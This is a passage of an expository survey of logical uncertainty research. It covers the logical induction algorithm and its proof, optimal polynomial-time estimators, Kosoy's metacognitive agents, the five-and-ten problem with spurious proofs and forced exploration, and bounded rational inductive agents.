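At a price of 0.6, A orders one share and B offers half a share. At 0.7, A orders nothing and B still offers half a share. Between these prices, the combined order is for $10(0.7-p)-0.5$ shares, which is zero at $p=0.65$. At that price, A buys the half share that B sells. A gains 17.5 cents from B if $\phi$ is true and loses 32.5 cents to B if $\phi$ is false, so the combined order gains nothing in either case.

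Sometimes there is no such price. If the combined order buys $\phi$ at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at one dollar, where a buyer can't profit. If the order sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at zero, where a seller can't profit.

With many sentences, MarketMaker can't set the prices one at a time, because the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts all the prices together. Let $V$ be a list of trial prices, and let $T_n(V)[\phi]$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that the order buys at those prices. The rule replaces each price by

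$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\phi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ V(\phi)+T_n(V)[\phi]\bigr)\bigr).$$

It raises the price of whatever the order buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it works. The possible price lists form a cube, with one dimension for each sentence in the order. The rule is continuous because the order is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point, one of three things is true of each sentence:

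- The order neither buys nor sells it.
- The order buys it, and its price is one dollar.
- The order sells it, and its price is zero.

The order cannot gain on any sentence in any of these cases, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and applying the rule repeatedly may never reach it. In the example, a trial price of 0.5 leads to a net order to buy one share, which raises the price to 1. At 1, a net sale of half a share lowers the price back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats forever.

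MarketMaker instead goes through the possible lists of fractions as prices, one at a time. For each list, it calculates what the order would gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. It stops at the first list where the gain never exceeds $2^{-n}$. The search always ends, because every list of prices close enough to a fixed point passes the test.

The allowance halves each day. On day 3 it is 12.5 cents, so a price of 2/3 for $\phi$ is acceptable, because the traders would together sell a sixth of a share and gain at most 11.1 cents. On day 4 the allowance is 6.25 cents, so 2/3 is too high. By day 10, the price must be within 0.0003 of 0.65. Over all days, the traders' combined orders gain less than $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots=1$ dollar.

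MarketMaker can therefore protect the reasoner against any one trader. To protect her against all the efficiently computable traders, the algorithm has to combine their orders into one, so that the combination would exploit the market if any of the traders would.

### Budgeter: a limit on each trader's debts

Simply adding the orders would not work. If one trader gains 1,000 dollars a day and another loses the same amount, their combined order gains nothing, so MarketMaker would accept prices that the first trader exploits. Leaving out the traders with unlimited losses would not work either, because no program can identify them all in advance.

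Budgeter solves this by giving a trader a debt limit of $b$ dollars. If the trader's net worth was $-b$ or lower in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. Otherwise, it looks at each world that is still plausible and compares what today's order would lose there with what the trader has left there, which is $b$ plus its net worth so far. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales down the whole order just enough to prevent this. The scaling factor is

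$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\Bigl(1,\ \dfrac{\text{loss from today's order in } W}{b+\text{net worth so far in } W}\Bigr)}.$$

The loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not set yet, so the scaling factor is a formula in those prices. The formula uses only the permitted operations, so the scaled order is still continuous.

For example, suppose the deductive process has proved $\phi$, and A and B trade half a share of it every day at 65 cents. B has a debt limit of one dollar. $\phi$ is now true in every plausible world, so B loses 17.5 cents a day and is down 87.5 cents after five days. On the sixth day, Budgeter cuts B's order so that it can lose only the remaining 12.5 cents, and from the seventh day B is out of the market. With no seller to balance A, who would profit at any price below 70 cents, MarketMaker has to set the price at about 70 cents or more. Another trader who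 buys proved sentences at anything below 99 cents would push the price higher.

Only Budgeter uses the deductive process. MarketMaker limits the order's gain in every world, including those that deduction has already eliminated. A proof changes the prices by reducing the number of worlds in which Budgeter values the traders' holdings. Traders who bet against the theorem run out of money, and those who bet on it no longer need to keep money in reserve in case it is false.

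Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader whose net worth stays above $-b$ in every plausible world. This matters for the proof because a trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so Budgeter never interferes with it when $b$ is large enough.

### TradingFirm: one order from all traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can determine for every program whether it runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the standard trick of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, the algorithm runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial gives for $n$. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others.

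TradingFirm also has no way of knowing how large a debt limit a trader needs, so it uses all of them. It includes a copy of each trader $k$ for every whole-dollar limit $b$ and gives that copy the weight $2^{-k-b}$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$. The combined order for day $n$ is

$$F_n=\sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b},$$

where $B_n^{k,b}$ is trader $k$'s order after Budgeter has applied the limit $b$.

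The sum contains infinitely many copies of each trader, but a program can still compute it. Each trader's orders so far are formulas, from which the program can calculate an upper bound on the trader's losses so far. Debt limits above this bound make no difference, so all the copies with such limits place the same order, and the program can combine them by adding up their weights.

Because of the weights, the whole firm has limited losses. A copy with limit $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, so together the copies can lose at most

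$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

dollars in any plausible world.

The copies also make a bad trader lose influence gradually. If B keeps losing 17.5 cents a day, its copy with a one-dollar limit drops out after about six days, the copy with a two-dollar limit after about eleven, and so on. Each time a copy drops out, the total weight of B's remaining copies is half what it was before.

### The daily loop and the proof

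On each day $n$, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. The deductive process outputs $D_n$.
2. The first $n$ traders write their orders, as formulas in the day's prices, and Budgeter applies every debt limit to each of them.
3. TradingFirm adds up the results with their weights.
4. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the total order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These are the reasoner's probabilities for the day.

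In a single line,

$$P_n=\mathrm{MarketMaker}_n\bigl(\mathrm{TradingFirm}_n(P_1,\dots,P_{n-1}),\ P_1,\dots,P_{n-1}\bigr).$$

The early prices are almost meaningless. On day 1 there is only one trader, and every sentence it doesn't trade has price 0, which can include "$1+1=2$". The prices improve as traders that exploit such mistakes join the market and profit.

The proof that the algorithm produces a logical inductor is now short. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It has a number $k$ on TradingFirm's list. The firm ignores its orders before day $k$, but these are finitely many and can change its net worth by only a limited amount, so the trader still exploits the market without them. Its losses are also limited, so there is some $b$ for which Budgeter never touches its orders. The firm holds this copy with weight $2^{-k-b}$, and all the other copies together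 lose at most 2 dollars. In every plausible world, therefore,

$$\text{net worth of the firm}\ \ge\ 2^{-k-b}\times(\text{net worth of the copy})-2.$$

The copy's net worth has no upper limit, so the firm's has none either. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's net worth below 1 dollar in every world. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

This argument also limits how much each trader can win. The firm's net worth is below 1, so the copy's must be below $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. If the tenth trader on the list starts on day 10 and never owes as much as a dollar, it can make at most 6,144 dollars. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about $8\times10^{30}$ dollars. So if only a trader late in the list can detect a pattern, the reasoner may lose an enormous sum before the guarantee takes effect.

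The proof uses the polynomial-time limit only to ensure that a program can list the traders, so it would also work for any other class of traders that a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as running time proportional to $n^2$, would give a market that is faster to compute but misses more patterns. MarketMaker would still have to search through lists of prices by brute force. MIRI describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient.

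### Forerunners, and a misleading comparison

Before logical induction, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had already introduced the idea of choosing a probability so that a continuous betting strategy can't profit from it. They called it defensive forecasting in 2005. A forecaster announces a probability for one event at a time, such as rain tomorrow, and a sceptic bets against it. If the sceptic's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can always find a probability at which the bet wins nothing. A single event doesn't require Brouwer's theorem. If the strategy crosses from buying to selling at some price, the forecaster announces that price. Otherwise, the forecaster announces 1 if the strategy always buys and 0 if it always sells.

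Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of learning through a market to Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used similar mechanisms to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Logical induction extends the idea to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the market's own prices and sentences on which no bet will ever pay out.

The algorithm also has much in common with Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction from the 1960s, which favours short programs in the same way as AIXI. Some writers call the algorithm Garrabrant induction to match the name Solomonoff induction. Both methods have computable and uncomputable versions, and Solomonoff induction becomes computable if one limits the running time of the programs it considers. It is therefore misleading to say, as these writers do, that the difference is that only Garrabrant's method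 is computable.

Conversely, if traders have unlimited time, every computable market can be exploited by some trader. The trader could run the market's own program to learn today's price of the paradoxical sentence $\chi$ in advance, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share and win at least 50 cents. Such an order counts as continuous because it doesn't depend on the prices. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each such sentence before betting on the next, the trader could repeat this forever at limited risk. A computable logical inductor avoids this only because it takes more time to compute its prices than any trader is allowed.

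More importantly, a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction must predict the entire stream of data, while a trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest. A trader whose only rule is that the prices of a sentence and its negation should add up to a dollar can make money whenever they don't. The prices will therefore come to reflect that rule, even for conjectures about which traders have no other information.

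## Probabilities for hard computations: optimal estimators and agents that decide what to compute

A logical inductor prices every sentence of its language, including sentences that no computation will ever settle. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, started from a narrower kind of question, one that a computer could answer in a known amount of time if only the reasoner had that long. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrate it with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend claims that the number is composite and offers you 10 to 1 that he is right. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. About 6% of numbers this size are prime, and ruling out multiples of 2, 3 and 5 multiplies the chance by $2\times\frac32\times\frac54=3.75$. That gives roughly 22%, so you take the bet. (You lose, because the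 number is $271\times28099$.)

Anyone can settle this bet by testing the number. Kosoy and Appel contrast it with the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers, which are numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors. Nobody knows how long that claim would take to settle, and if it is true, no search will ever confirm it. They find it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability. They therefore base their theory on average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on typical instances, instead of formal logic.

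### What makes an estimate optimal

A *distributional estimation problem* consists of a function $f$ that assigns a number to each string of bits, within fixed bounds, and a probability distribution $D^k$ over strings for each size $k$. For a yes-or-no question, $f(x)$ is 1 or 0. An estimator is a program $P$ that receives $k$ and a random instance $x$ and outputs a guess at $f(x)$ in time polynomial in $k$. It is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

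$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\bigl[(P(k,x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\bigl[(Q(k,x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/k^d$ for every $d$. The definition needs this allowance because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many instances. Kosoy and Appel measure squared error because someone who thinks a claim has probability $p$ expects the smallest squared error by reporting exactly $p$.

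Primality has had a polynomial-time test since 2002, so under the full definition an optimal estimator just gives the right answer. The example becomes useful if estimators can see only the size of the number. Kosoy and Appel motivate their definition with a similar finite model, in which the reasoner sees only a summary of the instance and the best estimate is the average of $f$ over all instances with that summary.

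Suppose half the instances are numbers near $10^7$ and half are near $10^{14}$, all without factors of 2, 3 or 5. The prime number theorem gives probabilities of $3.75/\ln 10^7$, or 23.3%, for the smaller numbers and 11.6% for the larger ones. If a fraction $p$ of a group is prime, a guess of $q$ for the whole group has a mean squared error of

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero at $q=p$, so the error for the smaller numbers is 0.179. Calling them all composite would give an error of 0.233, and guessing one half would give 0.25. The right probability depends on what the reasoner can compute. An estimator that is also allowed to divide by 7 assigns probability 0 to the one-seventh of the smaller numbers that are divisible by 7 and 27.1% to the rest, which lowers the error to 0.170.

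For some problems, polynomial-time computation cannot noticeably improve on a constant guess. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist. Suppose $g$ is a one-way function that is also one-to-one, and we choose random strings $x$ and $y$ and reveal $g(x)$ and $y$. The task is to guess whether the number of places where $x$ and $y$ both have a 1 is odd. The revealed strings determine the answer, since only one $x$ fits, yet Kosoy and Appel prove that the constant guess of one half is an optimal estimator. If another estimator had an error noticeably smaller than $1/4$, a program could toss a coin with that estimator's output as its bias and guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin rules this out.

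### Errors that no efficient test can predict

Optimality has a nearly equivalent form that is often easier to use. Let $S$ be any efficient test, a program that looks at the instance and the estimate and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with every such test:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))\bigr]\approx 0.$$

Kosoy and Appel interpret $S$ as an adversary who sees each estimate and tries to predict whether it is too high or too low. In the primality example, an adversary who looks only at a number's size can't do this, but one who checks divisibility by 7 can, because every estimate for a multiple of 7 is too high.

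To see why an optimal estimator passes, suppose its errors have correlation $c$ with some test $S$. Replacing $P$ by $P-cS$ changes the mean squared error by $-2c^2+c^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$, a reduction of at least $c^2$. If no rival estimator can improve on $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then $c$ is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Constructing the rival requires an approximate value of $c$, which takes a few bits of *advice*. Advice is a string fixed in advance for all instances of a given size $k$, and it need not be computable. Conversely, an estimator whose errors are uncorrelated with every efficient test is optimal, and this direction requires no advice.

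Calibration follows from a suitable choice of test. Let $S$ be 1 when the estimate lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. If a fraction $\alpha$ of instances receive such estimates, the average of $f$ over them lies between $a$ and $b$, give or take $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is 1%, the margin is one percentage point. If only one instance in a million has an estimate in the range, the margin is 1, which allows any average from 0 to 1.

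The same condition implies that optimal estimates are unique, up to small differences. If $P$ and $Q$ both satisfy it, then $P-Q$ is an efficient test, so it is uncorrelated with the errors of both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]\approx0$.

Kosoy and Appel also recover much of ordinary probability theory. Adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other". Multiplying the estimates for two properties gives an optimal estimate for "both" if the properties are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't help an efficient program estimate the other. Conditional probability has two natural definitions. One divides the estimate for "$L$ and $M$" by the estimate for $M$. The other is an optimal estimator for $L$ on instances where $M$ is guaranteed to hold. The two definitions agree as long as $M$ is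 not too rare.

Conditional estimates can be meaningful where the condition is false. In classical logic everything follows from a false statement, so the question of what would be true of $x$ if $M$ were true has no useful answer when $M$ is false. But Kosoy and Appel prove that if efficient programs cannot tell that $M$ is false, so that the estimate for $M$ never gets too close to zero, then any two optimal conditional estimators nearly agree on average over all instances, including those where $M$ is false. If some efficient program computes $f$ correctly whenever $M$ is true, the conditional estimates will roughly match its output even where $M$ is false. They note that such "what if" values might help with paradoxes in decision theory, where an agent must consider actions it will not take.

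### When an optimal estimator exists

Proving an estimator optimal usually means proving that no efficient program can do better, and complexity theorists find such proofs very hard. Kosoy and Appel get around this with a weaker standard of error, which separates the size of the instance from the time budget $k$. An estimator may fall noticeably short of a rival at some budgets, but its shortfalls $\varepsilon(k)$ must have a finite weighted total,

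$$\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\varepsilon(k)}{k\log k}<\infty,$$

with a bound that grows only very slowly with the size of the instance.

By this standard, every problem has an optimal estimator if the program receives advice whose length grows logarithmically. The advice specifies the best short program for the given size and budget. Another program with polynomially more time might still do better, but such improvements can't add up to more than the initial error, because the error can't fall below zero. The weights $1/(k\log k)$ make each step from $k$ to a fixed power of $k$ count about equally, which keeps the total of all these improvements finite. The advice might take a lot of computation to find, or be uncomputable.

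A second existence theorem avoids this cost for problems where an efficient program can generate random instances together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, it is easy to multiply two random primes and record a digit of the smaller one, but hard to recover the digit from the product. The estimator for such a problem works in four steps:

1. It generates about $(\log k)^2$ instances with answers.
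2. It runs every program up to a length proportional to $\log k$ on all of them, for time $k$ each. The number of such programs is only polynomial in $k$.
3. It selects the program with the smallest total squared error.
4. It runs that program on the instance it actually has to judge.

The estimator needs no advice beyond what the generator of instances uses, and it is still optimal against rivals that receive logarithmic advice.

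Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the answer is the same for all instances of a given size, but no efficient program can compute it. If one estimator always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, one of them is exactly right at each size. An optimal estimator would have to be nearly as accurate as both at every size, so it would have to compute the answer, which we assumed no efficient program can do.

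Reductions extend these results from one problem to another by translating instances of problem A into instances of problem B, so that an estimator for B also works for A. To preserve optimality, Kosoy and Appel require that a program can approximately reverse the translation by taking a typical instance of B and drawing a random instance of A that translates to it. Otherwise a competing estimator for A might use information that the translation discards. Even with this requirement, some problems are *complete*, meaning that every problem in a large class reduces to them. One such class consists of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, with instances that an efficient program can sample. Its complete problem has an optimal estimator with advice of logarithmic length. It probably has none without advice, since that would give surprisingly fast algorithms for some problems in NP.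 Kosoy and Appel leave open whether advice of constant length is enough.

### Average instances against single sentences

MIRI presented the theory in 2016 as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty, the same problem that logical induction addresses. But an optimal estimate is a probability only relative to a distribution over questions. The theory guarantees nothing about 7614829 in particular, and an estimator could be badly wrong on any set of instances that the distribution almost never produces. A logical inductor needs no such distribution and assigns each sentence its own probability, which converges even if arithmetic never decides the sentence.

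In exchange, Kosoy and Appel bound how fast the error shrinks. Under the strict definition, the extra error at size $k$ is smaller than any inverse power of $k$, although the constants may be large. The logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long prices can take to become reasonable. The known logical inductor also has to run longer than any polynomial-time trader to resist them all, whereas an optimal estimator itself runs in polynomial time. This makes the estimator closer to something one could build, but searching through every short program is still far from practical, and for many problems the estimator depends on advice that nobody knows how to find.

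A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. Kosoy and Appel say they have constructed systems of estimators that estimate functions of their own outputs, using a fixed-point theorem and random advice, but they leave those results out of the paper.

### Running a program as an action

Both theories describe a reasoner who receives questions. An agent also has to decide which questions are worth its time. Kosoy later proposed making this decision part of the learning problem, in a framework she first called Turing reinforcement learning and then metacognitive agents. She connects a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from experience which actions bring reward, to a general-purpose computer. One of the agent's actions is to run a program, and the program's output comes back as an observation. The agent can then learn about mathematics the same way it learns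 about its surroundings.

The agent cannot hold a complete hypothesis about what every program will output, so Kosoy uses incomplete ones. A hypothesis might state only that two programs always agree. In her example, a short but slow program predicts some feature of the environment. The agent needs few observations to learn this, because the hypothesis is simple, but the program may finish too late to be useful. A long, fast program computes the same function, but learning it from the environment alone would take many more observations. With a computer, the agent can run both programs on practice inputs and find that they agree, without making any new observations of the environment. Kosoy offered the example as a way to realise Demski's idea that an agent can learn a great deal about a situation by reasoning before encountering it. Demski also hoped that by practising on programs it can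 run, an agent would learn to judge harder ones that it can't.

Kosoy formalises such a hypothesis as a *metalaw*,

$$\Lambda:\Pi\to\square\bigl(\Gamma\times(A\times O)^\omega\bigr).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $\Gamma$ is the set of possible outcomes of the computations, and $(A\times O)^\omega$ is the set of infinite histories of actions and observations, including exchanges with the computer. The metalaw assigns each policy a set of probability distributions over pairs of an outcome in $\Gamma$ and a history. The square denotes such sets. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in its set.

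The metalaw determines what counts as regret. Suppose the agent is offered a bet on one of the smaller numbers from the primality example, winning $10 if the number is prime and losing $1 if it is not. An agent that never uses its computer should accept, and expects to gain $1.56. If there is time for a primality test, the agent can run it and accept only if the number is prime, which raises the expected gain to $2.33. A standard that ignores the computer would be too lenient, since an agent could meet it while gaining 77 cents less per bet than it could have. But if the test takes longer than the agent has, a standard that assumes logical omniscience would require an expected gain of $2.33, which the agent cannot reach. Low regret under the metalaw requires the agent to do as well as the best policy for using the computer, including its delays.

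This only defines success, which is much less than Kosoy and Appel established for estimators. When Kosoy introduced Turing reinforcement learning, she expected known regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses to show that it outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning with the same resources, but she had not worked out the details. A full result would have to show that an efficient agent can achieve low regret for a rich class of metalaws. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) surveys the wider programme. According to a later comment on it, the programme still has more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

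## Acting on logical beliefs: the five-and-ten problem and bounded inductive agents

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about what a given program will do. An agent that is itself a program might use these probabilities to make decisions. It would estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. This method can fail even when the agent wants only money and is choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

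The five-and-ten problem can arise when the agent can predict its own choice. If it is certain that it will take the 5, it gives probability 0 to taking the 10. Calculating its expected utility given that it takes the 10 then means dividing by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so the laws of probability don't limit what it may believe would happen if it took the 10. If it believes the 10 would bring it nothing, it takes the 5 and never finds out that it was wrong. *5 and 10* gives an informal version in which the agent reasons that because it maximises money, choosing the 5 would mean that the 5 is worth more, so it should choose the 5.

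### The proof-based version

Demski and Garrabrant make the problem precise with two short programs. The universe program pays the agent whatever bill it takes. The agent program can read the code of both programs, and spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $x$, and if it takes the 10 it gets $y$". If it finds a proof with $x>y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to find no such proof.

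The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal theories such as Peano arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it also proves $P$. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
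3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true too, because in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's theory can prove this from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, so the agent cannot correct its mistake by thinking longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and describes an agent that fails because a malicious program gives it such a proof. UDT (updateless decision theory) picks the response to each observation by its expected utility under the prior, before updating on that observation.

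A spurious proof may mislead the agent even without the example's rule of taking the 10 by default and the 5 only if it finds a proof. Suppose the agent instead searches for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest proofs first. It then takes the 10, because the true consequences have very short proofs. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the proofs of the true consequences get longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

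It also doesn't help much if the agent is slightly unsure what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can calculate what to expect if it turns right, but it expects to be insane in that case, which is a bad reason for always turning left.

### The version for logical inductors

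Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes the same failure in an agent that relies on a logical inductor instead of proofs. On day $n$ the agent takes a bill $A_n$ and gets utility $U_n=A_n/10$, which is 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. If $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation implied by the day's prices, its program is

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n[U_n\mid A_n=5]>\mathbb{E}_n[U_n\mid A_n=10]\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

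Whether this agent learns to take the 10 depends on the traders. The logical induction algorithm gives more weight to traders near the top of its list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Garrabrant considers a similar market in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition is false. To bet on $X$ given $C$ at price $p$ using ordinary shares, a trader buys one share of "$X$ and $C$" and sells $p$ shares of $C$. If $C$ is false, none of these shares pays anything.

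The rich trader bets that the utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and about 0 if it takes the 10. These bets set the market's expectations, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and its bets about the 10 are called off because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day. A rival can correctly bet that taking the 10 would yield 1, but that bet is called off too, so the rival never earns enough to change the price. The agent takes the 5 forever, even though no trader exploits the market.

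This is a worst case, since Garrabrant shows only that some logical inductors behave this way. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that researchers often have to imagine a hostile trader because the dynamics of logical inductors are so hard to analyse. He adds that making the inductor respect truth tables and give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved would fix this example. That would not help with the decisions the example stands for, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Benson-Tilsen, who wrote up an early scheme for choosing with logical inductors, says that it also "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

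Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet on each action, so that the market never gives any action too low a probability. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes took the 10, because the trader's bets about the 10 are called off whenever the agent doesn't take it.

### Forced exploration

The standard way to ensure this is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. Garrabrant's version adds a rule that the agent takes the 5 if the market's probability that it will do so is below $\varepsilon$, and a matching rule for the 10. (Proof-based agents can use a similar "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action takes it immediately.) The false bets about the 10 then lose money whenever the agent explores, and in the long run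 the agent takes the 5 at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.

One obvious problem is that an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes do something disastrous on purpose. Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it expects the action to be best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the consequences may differ. Exploration has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the agent could treat exploratory days as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. But then the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably.

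In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. The interviewer may not predict a theft that happens only through random exploration, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if it then stole as a policy, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

Garrabrant gives a numerical example in which the utility also depends on the market's probability $p$ that the agent will take the 5:

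$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,p}{1000}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the agent usually takes the 10, then $p$ is about 0.01 and a typical day is worth 0.011. If it usually takes the 5, $p$ is about 0.99 and a typical day is worth 0.104, more than nine times as much. But the market can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so $p$ is the same whichever bill the agent takes that day. The agent always sees the 10 bring in 0.005 more than the 5, so it learns to take the 10. For the same reason, it would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

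In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", if some of the mathematics works out.

### Bounded rational inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach, in which an agent must not keep rejecting a recommendation without ever trying it. In each round $t$, the agent faces a *decision problem*, a finite set of options. It chooses one, announces an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

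A *hypothesis* has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. For example, in an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld imagines a chess player's advisers, one of whom says that a particular knight move will score 0.6 points on average. The agent is judged relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit.

A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set $M$ of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's *record* on these tests is the total reward minus the total it promised:

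$$R_T=\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is an agent that meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate does not exceed its average reward. Formally, for every $\delta>0$, the average of $e_t-r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is at most $\delta$ once $T$ is large enough.
- **Coverage.** For every hypothesis in the class, either its promise exceeds the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent has a test set for it on which its record, checked at the rounds where it promises more, falls towards minus infinity.

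No overestimation and coverage are each easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimation by always taking a bad option and estimating its reward correctly, and it can satisfy coverage by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can then promise more. To meet both, the agent must earn what reliable hypotheses promise.

In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a utility of 1. Its record on any test set is 0, so the agent can estimate less than 1 only finitely often. The agent's average reward must therefore approach 1, which requires taking the 10 in almost every round. A wealthy trader can't prevent this by making bets that are never settled.

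### Betting on a far digit of π

Suppose that in every round $t$ one option pays 0.4 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the $2^t$-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The position of the digit doubles each round, so the agent soon can't compute it in time. Nobody has proved that such digits are unpredictable to a fast program, but they appear to be, and the example assumes it. The digit option is then worth 1/2 to the agent. Three hypotheses show how a BRIA learns this:

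| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Digit option | 0.49 | about 0.50 | about +100 |
| Digit option | 0.60 | about 0.50 | about −1,000 |

The sure option always pays the 0.4 its hypothesis promises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.4. The agent could meet this requirement by taking the sure option forever. But if its estimates stayed at 0.4, the hypothesis that promises 0.49 would promise more in every round. The agent would then have to test that hypothesis infinitely often and see its record fall without limit. The record rises instead, so the agent's estimates must reach 0.49 and, by the same argument, 0.499 and every other number below 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn about 1/2 on average, which requires taking the digit option in almost every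 round.

The agent can keep estimating less than 0.6 because the hypothesis that promises 0.6 loses about 0.1 per test. The agent must still test that hypothesis infinitely often, but the tests can become increasingly rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why hypotheses have to promise rewards. A simpler agent would follow whichever policy had earned more when tested. For example, each round might offer a choice among sure payments, and the agent might compare the policy of taking the largest payment with a worse one. If it tests the better policy mainly in rounds where every payment is small, the worse policy will look better. A promise can vary with the round, so the agent compares each reward with the amount promised for that round.

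### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA using an auction. Each hypothesis has virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money and therefore their influence.

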